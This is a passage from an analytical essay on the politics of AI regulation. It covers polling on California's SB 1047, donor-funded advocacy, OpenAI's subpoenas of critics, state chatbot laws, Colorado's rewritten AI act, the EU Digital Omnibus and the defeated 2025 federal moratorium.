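| AIPI | Early August | California voters | 65% | 25% | 72% |
| Rosenblatt | August 9–12 | Likely California voters | 28% | 46% | 38% |
| YouGov | September 11–13 | Registered voters nationwide | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| AIPI with Ball | September 13–14 | Likely California voters | 62% | 25% | 71% |

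The last column leaves out people who were neutral or unsure. Leaving them out removes about half of the 18-point gap between the two September polls, so the missing option explains much of why YouGov's figure is higher. The rest of the gap could come from the wording or from polling the whole country instead of California.

The wording of the questions is the obvious explanation for the Chamber's result. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. The next question described SB 1047 as a law that would create a new state agency, require "small startup companies" to pay potentially tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and might drive companies out of the state. The question included no argument for the bill and did not mention safety tests or catastrophes.

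Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". A push poll is an attempt to persuade people while pretending to ask their opinion. According to The American Prospect, which obtained the full questions, a spokesperson for the Chamber replied that the wording came directly from the bill's language on penalties. That defense is partly right, because the bill still included a new agency when the poll began, and fines could have reached tens of millions of dollars. But only a developer that had spent more than $100 million training a model could have been fined, which excludes nearly every small startup.

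The poll written with Ball is the best evidence, because neither side controlled the wording. Its question covered audits, a new state board, lawsuits by the attorney general and the possible harm to open-source AI, and 62 percent still supported the bill, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. After reading further arguments, 54 percent agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When the question named prominent people and groups on each side, the margin narrowed to 48 percent against 33. The later questions measured agreement with each side, so their results are not strictly comparable with the 62 percent, but they suggest that a well-funded campaign on both sides would have reduced the supporters' lead without reversing it.

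Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047 before the pollster described it. The polls therefore measured reactions to a short description, which is useful for judging whether a bill conflicts with the public's values. They could not show how many people would remember the bill a month later.

### Why 80 percent support can move no votes

Even AIPI acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political issues. In February 2025 YouGov surveyed 817 registered California voters for the American Civil Liberties Union. *CA Voters Support Crime Prevention Over Punishment* (2025) reports that 29 percent were most worried about rising prices, 23 percent about a president abusing his powers, 14 percent about employment and the economy, and 10 percent about immigration, leaving 24 percent for all other issues combined. The survey was conducted well before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging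 Face in July 2026, so voters may care more about AI now.

People can worry about AI without basing their vote on it. A Pew survey cited by the R Street Institute found that 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25 percent rated its benefits as high. The survey question asked about AI alone, but voters must weigh it against rent, wages and immigration, usually with only two serious candidates to choose from.

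Suppose 80 percent of a legislator's voters support an AI bill and 20 percent oppose it. One supporter in 200 would switch candidates over the bill. So would 3 in 100 opponents, because some of them work for companies that the bill might hurt. The legislator's vote then puts these shares of the electorate at risk:

Voting against the bill: 0.80 × 0.005 = 0.4 percent

Voting for the bill: 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.6 percent

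Opposing the bill is the safer choice for a legislator, although supporters outnumber opponents four to one. If one supporter in 100 would switch votes over the bill, opposing it would risk losing 0.8 percent of the vote, and supporting it would become safer. In this example, a campaign would achieve more by doubling the number of committed supporters than by raising support from 80 to 90 percent.

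Newsom had even less to fear from California's voters in 2024, since term limits barred him from running for governor again. The polls may have helped more in the legislature, where they showed members that a vote for SB 1047 would not be unpopular, though broad support of this kind does not make it dangerous to vote no.

### Do a few donors stand in for the public?

Critics can accept the polls and still object to who chose the subject. A small number of rich people believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They fund research centers, advocacy groups and sometimes the polls, and legislators then hear that "the public" wants rules against catastrophes. Without this influence, the public might have asked first for protection against fraud or unemployment. The R Street Institute argues that repeated contact with lawmakers lets advocates legitimize some ways of seeing a problem and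 push others aside, especially on a new subject that few officials understand. The AI companies' critics are then setting the agenda in the same way that experts said the companies do.

Groups funded by donors are also harder for the public to hold to account than groups funded by their members. A union that ignores its members may lose their votes and dues, but Californians who dislike Encode's bills have no votes or dues to withhold from it. And some donors have business interests in AI. Moskovitz, for example, was an early investor in Anthropic, which later supported SB 53.

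The usual reply is that nearly all public-interest advocacy depends on patrons. The Rockefeller Institute's *Campaign Contribution Limits* (1999) points out that even groups trying to reduce the role of large contributors in elections have depended on gifts from foundations and wealthy individuals. Business lobbies have large patrons too. Walker cites an estimate that in the 1940s about 5 percent of the National Association of Manufacturers' members supplied half of its money. If reliance on a few donors disqualified a group from speaking for others, few environmental or civil rights groups would qualify, and advocacy would be left mostly to industry.

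That reply shows only that AI safety groups are normal. Normal groups may also misrepresent the people they claim to speak for, so the polls matter more. The poll written with Ball makes it hard to argue that donors imposed SB 1047 on an unwilling public. The same poll asked respondents which of only two things worried them more, and 54 percent chose bad actors using AI while 31 percent chose big companies' power. A poll about an existing bill can show that the public accepts the donors' priorities, but it can't show that the public would have chosen them.

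A harder test would be whether the groups followed donors or the public when the two disagreed. The closest published evidence comes from the compromise over SB 1047. AIPI reported in August 2024 that Californians preferred the stronger version of the bill to the changes Anthropic wanted, but Wiener made several of those changes anyway. His need for allies explains this better than pressure from donors does.

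AI companies can also be patrons. Anthropic has given money to Public First, which supports candidates who favor AI rules. As of April 2026, OpenAI was the only funder of the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, a political committee to which it had pledged $10 million. The committee grew out of a contest over California ballot measures on chatbots and children, in which OpenAI first proposed a measure to compete with one from the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Someone who saw only the coalition's name would probably take it for a parents' organization. Parents may still agree with its proposals, but its funding gives them reason to check what the proposals leave out.

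### One public or several?

Supporters of AI regulation often want different rules. Safety researchers worry about mass casualties, actors about copies of their faces and voices, and Economic Security California Action about who controls computing power. SB 1047 addressed both mass casualties and control of computing power. SAG-AFTRA's letter to Newsom focused mainly on its members' worries, though a later open letter from people in entertainment put more emphasis on catastrophic risk.

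Ball criticized this alliance after the veto. He wrote that some of the actors Encode recruited dismissed catastrophic risk and supported the bill because they disliked AI in general. He feared that safety advocates, many of whom welcome new technology, would form an "unholy alliance" with unions and anti-disinformation campaigners and end up backing anything that hurt AI. One prominent advocate had already suggested a single large bill to satisfy all these groups. Ball instead proposed splitting SB 1047 into smaller measures on subjects such as audits, whistleblowers and transparency.

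In their account, the supporters replied that political allies need not agree on everything. They also doubted that a milder bill would win over any opponents, because companies had ignored the concessions in SB 1047. Ball later turned out to be at least partly right on that point, because the startups dropped their opposition with the milder SB 53, although the trade associations did not. The alliance Ball disliked also survived, since unions and children's groups supported SB 53.

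People and groups with different fears about AI cooperate more easily on transparency than on most subjects. A union, a parent and a safety researcher can all use a company's published safety plan. They have less in common once lawmakers have to decide what AI may do. A ban on chatbots for children does not address the use of AI to make biological weapons, and strict limits on frontier models would not stop a studio from replacing actors with cheap models. "The public" in these contests is therefore a shifting coalition of organizations that a sponsor has to assemble again for each bill.

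### OpenAI's subpoenas

The few people who organize on behalf of a public of millions are easier to intimidate than the public itself. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in early August 2025 (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*), while the group was sponsoring SB 53. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The subpoenas came from a lawsuit in which Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was challenging its plan to become a more conventional business. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

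thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, a blog post highly critical of the company, reproduced the nine requests. Several asked about Musk's involvement with Encode. Others went further and asked for all of Encode's funding sources, with names, amounts and dates, and for all documents and communications about SB 53. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He said that Musk did not fund Encode and had nothing to do with the bill. Encode objected and handed over no documents, and by October OpenAI had not replied.

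Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the subpoenas as a routine step after an outside group had entered the case. He wrote that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. He added that lawyers commonly ask for "all" documents at first and narrow the request in negotiation. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported his statement that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on harmonizing it with other standards. Kwon also said the process server had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

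OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask about Musk, who owned a rival company and was suing OpenAI, but that does not easily explain why it requested everything about a state bill. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had been asking who paid for Encode's work on both the lawsuit and SB 53, so the request included the bill deliberately. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one."

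OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, at his home in Oklahoma. Johnston said he had no part in Musk's lawsuit and that the demand amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. Kwon replied that the group had campaigned in support of Musk's position. He also noted that this subpoena did not mention SB 53. That omission suggests OpenAI was interested in its critics more generally.

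Voters and journalists can reasonably ask who funds an advocacy group, but when a company asks by subpoena, the recipient spends far more than the sender. If answering one took $50,000 of legal work, a group with an annual budget of $500,000 would spend a tenth of it, while OpenAI would hardly notice the same expense. Donors may also give less if they expect their names to end up in a competitor's files. The subpoenas did not stop Encode, since SB 53 became law the following month, but nobody knows how many other groups decided to keep quiet.

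The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that all but one of the OpenAI Foundation's board members also sit on the company's board. The foundation could become one of the country's largest funders. Nonprofits now have another reason for caution, since those that apply for its grants would be asking for money from people who also oversee a company they may want regulated.

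## Why do some AI bills pass while others stall?

In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed 17 other AI bills, according to Law360's *California Governor Signs 17 AI-Related Laws, Creates Task Force* (2024). National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills into Law* (2024) lists 18. These bills are useful to compare with SB 1047 because the same legislature passed them and the same governor decided on them. They differed from SB 1047 mainly in who would pay, how much, and whether supporters could point to a particular person the bill would protect.

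### The bills of September 2024

Some of the new laws deal with sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images of a real person naked or in a sexual act. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) lists deepfake pornography among the concerns behind that year's laws. Victims are identifiable people who can testify before a committee. Most of the burden falls on people who make or spread the images, and they don't hire lobbyists. Social media companies may have to do some extra work, but few would want to defend such images in public. A law like this doesn't fit well into Wilson's scheme, because the people it burdens cannot openly organize against it.

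Two other bills protected performers from unauthorized digital replicas. AB 2602 requires contracts to include a reasonably specific description of how a studio will use an actor's digital replica. AB 1836 prohibits replicas of dead performers without their estates' permission. Newsom signed both at the headquarters of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, which had gone on strike the year before partly over this issue, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Newsom signs bills offering AI protections for actors* (2024). The bills set one organized interest, the union, against another, the studios. The union already had members, dues and staff, so it did not have to overcome free riding to campaign for them.

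On the same day, Newsom signed three bills on deepfakes in elections. Fortune (2024) reported that the bills signed that day put new duties on large platforms such as Facebook and X. Politicians are obvious targets of fake election videos, so legislators had a personal stake that they lacked in most AI bills.

Two other laws placed duties on AI developers. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish certain information about their training data, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A law by Senator Josh Becker requires developers of AI systems with more than 1 million monthly users to put an invisible watermark in the content their systems generate and to offer a tool that detects it, according to Pluribus News. Newsom was evidently willing to regulate large AI companies, at least when the rules required disclosure and did not restrict which models a company could release.

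### Two chatbot bills in 2025

The following year, the legislature sent Newsom two bills on the risks of "companion chatbots", AI systems that can sustain a relationship with a user. The definition is broad enough to include general assistants such as ChatGPT. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide in April 2025, and his family's lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking their help. On October 13, 2025, Newsom signed SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, and vetoed AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

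| | SB 243, signed | AB 1064, vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| **Main duty** | Tell users they are talking to AI if they might think otherwise; have a protocol for suicide and self-harm; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Do not offer companion chatbots to minors unless they are "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm |
| **Enforcement** | An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general could seek $25,000 per violation |
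| **Trade groups** | Two came to accept it; two opposed it | All four opposed it |
| **Common Sense Media** | Withdrew its support before the final vote | Supported it |

The two main duties differ much more than they may appear to. Suppose a million teenagers each have ten conversations a week with a chatbot that gives a seriously harmful answer in one conversation out of a million. That makes about ten such answers a week. A company that knows this can hardly call the harm unforeseeable, so AB 1064 might have forced it to exclude minors. Under SB 243, the company could keep serving them if it had a suitable protocol. Parents may find ten dangerous conversations a week intolerable, but excluding minors would also have ended millions of harmless ones.

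Newsom's veto message said AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of the products it covered. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) noted that trade groups had made similar criticisms in advertisements, opinion articles and letters. One of these groups was TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The industry argued publicly that the bill would take away useful tools such as AI tutors, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

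Lobbying also affected SB 243 before it reached Newsom. Early versions required independent audits, but legislators removed them "following industry engagement", TechNet later wrote. Other amendments exempted video games and smart speakers, and Newsom's office was consulted on the last changes, Lima-Strong reported. The advocacy groups Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California then withdrew their support over what they called "industry-friendly exemptions" (Lima-Strong, via ArcaMax).

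A milder bill, SB 243, probably made it easier for Newsom to veto AB 1064. Two trade groups, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress, came to support SB 243 as an alternative, and signing it let Newsom tell grieving parents that he had acted. Both bills had the same visible victims, so sympathy can't explain why only one became law. The size of the burden on companies and the industry's response to it explain the difference better.

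### The ballot measure and Adam's Law

Common Sense Media then prepared to take its proposal to California's voters. OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, prepared a rival measure. According to CalMatters, OpenAI's measure largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense Media's contained new bans. Under the terms of each, if both passed, only the one with more votes would take effect. If 55 percent of voters had approved the strict measure and 60 percent the mild one, only the mild one would have taken effect. A company can therefore try to block a strict measure by proposing a milder one, without asking anyone to vote against child safety.

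The two sides merged their measures on January 9, 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) said the joint proposal would require companies to estimate users' ages, give parents more control and prohibit advertising aimed at children. Some advocates suspected OpenAI had negotiated because it feared a ban like AB 1064's. Another critic, quoted by LAist, pointed out that the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure later, which would make it hard to respond to new dangers. The supporters needed 546,651 valid signatures but halted the effort after child-safety and civil society groups objected to the proposal and the process.

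The measure still influenced the law that followed. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks built on its framework in SB 1119, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), and the Senate passed the bill 39–0. The trade associations opposed the bill unless it was amended, but they welcomed the legislature's return to the subject. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a joint letter from April, called the bill an important step in the right direction and contrasted it with the ballot proposals, which would have limited the legislature's role. As with Alastair Mactaggart's privacy measure in 2018, the prospect of a public vote made a bill more appealing to companies.

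Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026, one of 13 bills on children's safety online that he signed that day (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law limits how long minors can talk to a chatbot, requires companies to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, and can make companies liable if they fail to act. Companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Adam's Law*). These duties go well beyond SB 243 but stop short of the near-ban in AB 1064 that Newsom had objected to.

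OpenAI supported the final bill, though a year earlier it had argued against separate state rules. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reported intense negotiations between the company and the bill's authors, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part. Anthropic avoided the law's duties because the company does not allow users under 18. Sam Altman also tried to speak with Newsom before the legislature's final vote, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. Nobody has disclosed which points were the most contentious, so it is hard to tell how much the companies won.

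Companies are bargaining over chatbot laws in other states too. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that they are trying to have the rules written to exempt some of their main products. A definition in a bill attracts much less attention than a vote against it, so under Culpepper's theory of quiet politics, definitions are a likely place to find industry influence.

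Adam's Law fits Wilson's account of entrepreneurial politics better than SB 53 does. It involved a scandal with a recognizable victim and legislators with a bill ready, and the final law placed substantial duties on a few companies. But passing it took two attempts and a threatened ballot measure, and by the end the company at the center of the scandal supported the bill.

### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

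The dispute over an AI bill may continue after it becomes law, as it did in Colorado. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed an act on "high-risk" AI systems, which help decide matters such as who gets a job or a place at school. The act required companies that built or used these systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unfair treatment of people because of characteristics such as race or sex. It was the first comprehensive state AI law in the country, but it never took effect in its original form.

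Colorado's legislature first moved the act's starting date from February to June 30, 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler). Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in federal court, which temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace (2026), *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Seventeen days later, Governor Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*).

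Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, which DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) treats as a central change. It also drops mandatory impact assessments. The remaining provisions mostly cover transparency, documentation and certain rights for consumers when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. Holland & Knight (2026) lists special accommodations for health care organizations, insurers, lenders, schools and medical devices. These industries all have their own lobbies. But the law also voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of these tools, so not every change favored business.

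The original law had two political weaknesses. Its costs fell on far more organizations than SB 1047's would have, because it covered businesses that used AI as well as those that built it. The people it protected were also hard to identify. Suppose a biased hiring system lowers 50,000 applicants' chance of an interview from 10 percent to 8 percent. As a result, 1,000 people miss out on an interview, but none of the 46,000 rejected applicants can tell whether they are among the 1,000, so a legislator has no identifiable victim to call as a witness.

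The lawsuit only partly explains the rewrite. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that legislators had been trying to revise the act since 2024. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the new version to growing concern about overregulation, which led to a bipartisan legislative committee whose recommendations the law adopted. The court order and pressure from Washington probably hurried the legislature and weakened anyone who wanted to keep the old duties. The two years between signing and the planned start also gave opponents time to organize before the law had helped anyone who would miss it.

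The surviving notice requirements could eventually help create the constituency that the first law lacked. An applicant who learns that an automated tool influenced a rejection can complain or look for others in the same position.

### How AI bills became partisan

Colorado's rewrite passed with broad support from both parties, even though Republicans and Democrats in the state had fought bitterly over an earlier bill on the same kind of harm. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, offers an explanation based on a survey of state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and a study of four sets of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

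The survey found considerable agreement on general questions. Of 129 respondents, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously. The parties disagreed more about methods. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats chose formal government regulation, compared with only 38 percent of Republicans. Only about 2 percent of the legislators invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

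The case studies suggest what turns agreement into a party fight:

| Law | What it required | Who took part | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Idaho, 2019** | Public access to information about tools that assess defendants before trial | Bail insurers helped write it | Unanimous |
| **Illinois, 2019** | Notice and consent when AI analyzes job interviews | No witnesses in the House committee | Bipartisan |
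| **Illinois, 2021** | Employers relying on such AI report applicants' race | Some legislators objected to the burden on small businesses | A small group of Republicans opposed it |
| **Colorado, 2021** | Insurers test their pricing systems for discrimination | Ten insurance associations against 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups | Party line |
| **Colorado, 2022** | Limits on facial recognition by police and schools | Six academics in favor; two industry witnesses against | Some Republicans in favor |

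Bills that presented AI as a new problem of secrecy or privacy attracted both parties, while bills about racial discrimination revived an old disagreement. In Idaho, no one voted against the bill after its sponsor dropped a requirement that the tools be free of bias and kept only the transparency rules. Jacobson and her colleagues call this kind of choice "subsystem shopping", in which a sponsor attaches an issue to whichever established policy area is likely to win it the most support. Colorado's legislators made a similar change when they replaced the duty to prevent discrimination with notices and consumer rights.

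Idaho also had a well-organized industry that supported regulation. Bail insurers earn money when defendants need bail, and risk assessments could let more defendants go free without it. The director of the insurers' trade association helped draft the bill and testified for it. The insurers resembled Yandle's bootleggers, with civil liberties groups as the Baptists. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that businesses threatened by AI can bring Republicans to support rules they would otherwise resist.

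According to the study, agreement on weak rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a notice requirement as a first step, while Republicans may accept it because it implicitly approves the use of AI or prevents stronger rules. The parties then disagree over the next step, as they did in Illinois. The study covers only bills that became law, so it cannot show how often party conflict killed a bill. Party conflict also can't explain Newsom's vetoes, since he and the legislators who introduced the bills were all Democrats.

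### Europe's Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act, strengthening one part and postponing another. The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. It bans "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, from December 2, 2026. It also delays the Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027.

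The ban and the delay affected very different victims. Someone who finds a fake nude photograph of herself online knows what happened and which kind of product caused it, while someone treated unfairly by a credit-scoring system usually knows neither. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, said the ban was a key part of its mandate (quoted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*). Because the amendment combined the ban with the delay, anyone who wanted the ban quickly had a reason to support both.

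There are two competing explanations for the delay. The official one is practical, because the detailed technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to show compliance were not going to be ready in time (Freshfields). Without them, an honest company might have spent heavily on tests and still not known whether it was obeying the law. Taylor Wessing (2026) also cites unclear governance and higher compliance costs than expected.

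The other explanation for the delay is lobbying. Tech Policy Press cites an analysis in which two watchdog groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that 69 percent of the European Commission meetings they examined in 2025 were with business. This shows who had access, but officials would often meet with the companies that have to follow the rules even if nobody wanted a delay. Critics also say the delay rewards companies that put risky systems on the market before the duties begin.

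Unready standards are a good explanation for why some delay happened, but they don't explain why the amendment also simplified some of the act's requirements or why the new date is fixed. With a fixed date, companies will keep the extra time even if the standards are finished early, and will face the same problem again if they are late. Lobbying is a more plausible explanation for these wider changes, though the evidence is circumstantial. The missing standards also helped lobbyists by letting them ask for more time without opposing the protections themselves.

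Industry did not get all it wanted. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) reported that businesses found the EU's broader deregulation too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the AI Act overregulates, called the changes more cosmetic than real and argued that Brussels had only given itself more time. The high-risk duties remain law, so the contest over them will probably resume before December 2027.

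### How well do Wilson's cells predict the results?

The table classifies each measure by who would mainly benefit and who would mainly bear the burden. "Light" duties mostly require companies to disclose information or follow procedures, while "heavy" ones restrict products or make companies responsible for preventing harm.

| Measure | Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's cell | Duties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
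| **Sexual deepfakes, California 2024** | Identifiable victims | Makers and spreaders of the images; platforms | None fits well | Heavy for offenders | Signed |
| **Performers' likenesses, California 2024** | Actors and their estates | Studios and other users of replicas | Interest-group | Moderate | Signed |
| **AB 2013 on training data, 2024** | The public; people whose work is used | AI developers | Entrepreneurial | Light | Signed |
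| **SB 1047, 2024** | Everyone | A few frontier developers | Entrepreneurial at first | Heavy | Vetoed |
| **SB 53, 2025** | Everyone | A few frontier developers | Entrepreneurial | Light | Signed |
| **SB 243 on chatbots, 2025** | Users, especially children | Chatbot companies | Entrepreneurial | Light | Signed |
| **AB 1064 on chatbots, 2025** | Children | Chatbot companies | Entrepreneurial | Heavy | Vetoed |
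| **SB 1119 on chatbots, 2026** | Children | Chatbot companies | Entrepreneurial | Heavy | Signed |
| **Colorado's AI act, 2024** | Applicants, borrowers and others | Developers and many businesses | Between entrepreneurial and majoritarian | Heavy | Signed, delayed, then replaced |
| **EU nudification ban, 2026** | Identifiable victims | Makers of the apps | None fits well | Heavy for a few | Adopted |
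| **EU high-risk duties, 2024** | People affected by AI decisions | Developers and users of the systems | Entrepreneurial | Heavy | Adopted, then postponed |

Wilson's cells alone predict little about whether a bill passes. Seven of the 11 measures are entrepreneurial, and of those, four were signed into law, two were vetoed and one was postponed. The weight of the duties predicts these seven outcomes better. All three measures with light duties became law, while three of the four with heavy duties were vetoed or postponed. Wilson's scheme classifies measures by who bears the costs but doesn't account for how large those costs are. Cameron's idea of softening a bill until some opponents stop fighting it partly makes up for that omission.

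Several cases do not fit:

- AB 2013 and SB 53 passed without a scandal, probably because they asked little of companies.
- AB 1064 failed although it had both a scandal and a sympathetic victim.
- Colorado's act imposed heavy duties and became law without either, though it did not last.
- SB 1119 succeeded despite its heavy duties. A visible victim, the threat of a ballot measure and OpenAI's support may all have helped, and a single case can't separate them.
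- Sexual deepfakes and nudification apps have makers who would lose a great deal from a ban but whom almost no politician will defend.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, it is easier to judge duties as light or heavy once the result is known, and rating SB 1119's duties as moderate would make the pattern neater. Second, the table includes only measures that reached a governor or were adopted in Brussels, but most bills die earlier and attract less notice. It also omits local votes on data centers, where the neighbors themselves have a concentrated stake. A fairer test would rate a large sample of bills at introduction, then follow each through committee, signature and the first years of enforcement.

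## Can the industry stop state laws from Washington?

Under a doctrine called preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. A company that fails to stop a state law can therefore try again in Congress, where one act could cancel California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and every similar law. AI companies and their allies have sought such an act since May 2025 but have not yet obtained one.

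### Why one decision is better than fifty

Suppose each of 50 legislatures has a 5 percent chance of passing a strict AI law in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92

Lobbying in all 50 states at $1 million each would cost $50 million, and even if it halved the odds of a strict law in every state, the industry would still have a 72 percent chance of facing at least one. If a $20 million campaign in Washington had a 30 percent chance of winning a law that preempts all 50 states, it would cut that risk from 92 percent to about 65 percent (0.7 × 0.92) for less than half the money.

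States copy one another's laws, because a bill that has passed in one state is easier to pass in the next. This copying seems to be recent. In *Making AI policy* (Grossmann 2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi described a study of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022 that found no sign of it. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws much like California's, which gives companies a reason to seek a federal decision before more states follow.

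Electric utilities also turned to a higher level of government in the early twentieth century. According to Parinandi, city politicians held prices down to please voters, which left the utilities unable to improve their equipment. The companies then approached state governments, which led to the creation of state utility commissions. Customers may have gained from better equipment, so a company that prefers a higher level of government isn't necessarily trying to escape regulation.

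A moratorium, by contrast, stops states from enforcing their AI laws and puts no federal rules in their place. In Wilson's terms, this is client politics. A few companies would save compliance costs and avoid liability, while the loss would fall on everyone whom state laws might have protected, most of whom would never know what they had missed. Sponsors do best if the measure passes before the losers notice, so they tend to move fast and put it inside a larger bill that legislators want for other reasons. Legislators who object to the moratorium must then vote against tax cuts or soldiers' pay to stop it.

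### The budget bill of 2025

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into President Trump's main budget bill in May 2025. With some exceptions, it would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models or automated decisions. The House passed the bill 215–214 on May 22. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterward that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. Her no vote would have defeated the bill as written, so hiding the controversial clause in a very long bill helped it pass the House.

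The Senate's rules made this harder. A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need to end debate, but each provision has to concern federal money. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition on broadband funds, so states that wanted the money would have to suspend their AI laws. By late June the condition applied to a new $500 million fund, though opponents feared that the wording also endangered much larger grants.

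On June 29 Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians' voices from AI imitation. They shortened the pause to five years and exempted laws on children's safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But an exempted law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics thought almost any effective law might fail that test. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and moved to strike the whole provision. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

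The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, a senator who favored it had nothing to gain from voting to keep it and might have had to defend the vote later. The only senator who did vote to keep it, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, had just announced that he would not run again. To strike it, opponents needed only four Republicans to join all 47 members of the Democratic caucus, and they already had Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri.

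### Who defeated the moratorium?

The opponents had little in common except their opposition.

| Opponents | What they did | What they stood to lose | Organized beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State attorneys general** | Forty, from both parties, wrote to Congress | Laws that they enforce | Yes, through a national association |
| **Governors** | Seventeen Republicans wrote to the party's leaders in Congress | The power to decide on their own states' laws | Yes, with paid staff |
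| **State legislators** | About 260 signed a letter | Their own bills | Partly |
| **Child-safety groups** | Campaigned alongside parents | Present and future protections for children | Yes, often with donors' money |
| **Musicians and actors** | Defended laws on voices and likenesses | Control over copies of themselves | Yes, through unions and trade associations |
| **Populist Republicans** | Hawley, Greene and the broadcaster Steve Bannon attacked the measure | Little money, but a cause popular with their followers | Loosely, around well-known figures |

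Almost none of this opposition came from a dispersed public organizing itself. Olson would have expected attorneys general and governors to act, because they form small groups in which each member would lose something valuable and would notice if the others stayed silent. They could also act together without agreeing about AI, since a governor who wanted no AI rules could still object to Congress making that choice for the state. Within six weeks, client politics had become interest-group politics. That shift is how Cameron expects such measures to lose, and it makes the 99–1 vote poor evidence that an unorganized public can beat an industry.

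The public still mattered indirectly. Voters elect governors and most attorneys general, and an official who has promised to protect children from chatbots has reason to fight for the power to do so. Residents also fund their state government through compulsory taxes, which removes the free-riding problem that Olson thought would keep large groups from acting. But state officials will defend their authority whether they use it well or badly, so they represent the public's interest in AI safety only when it coincides with their own.

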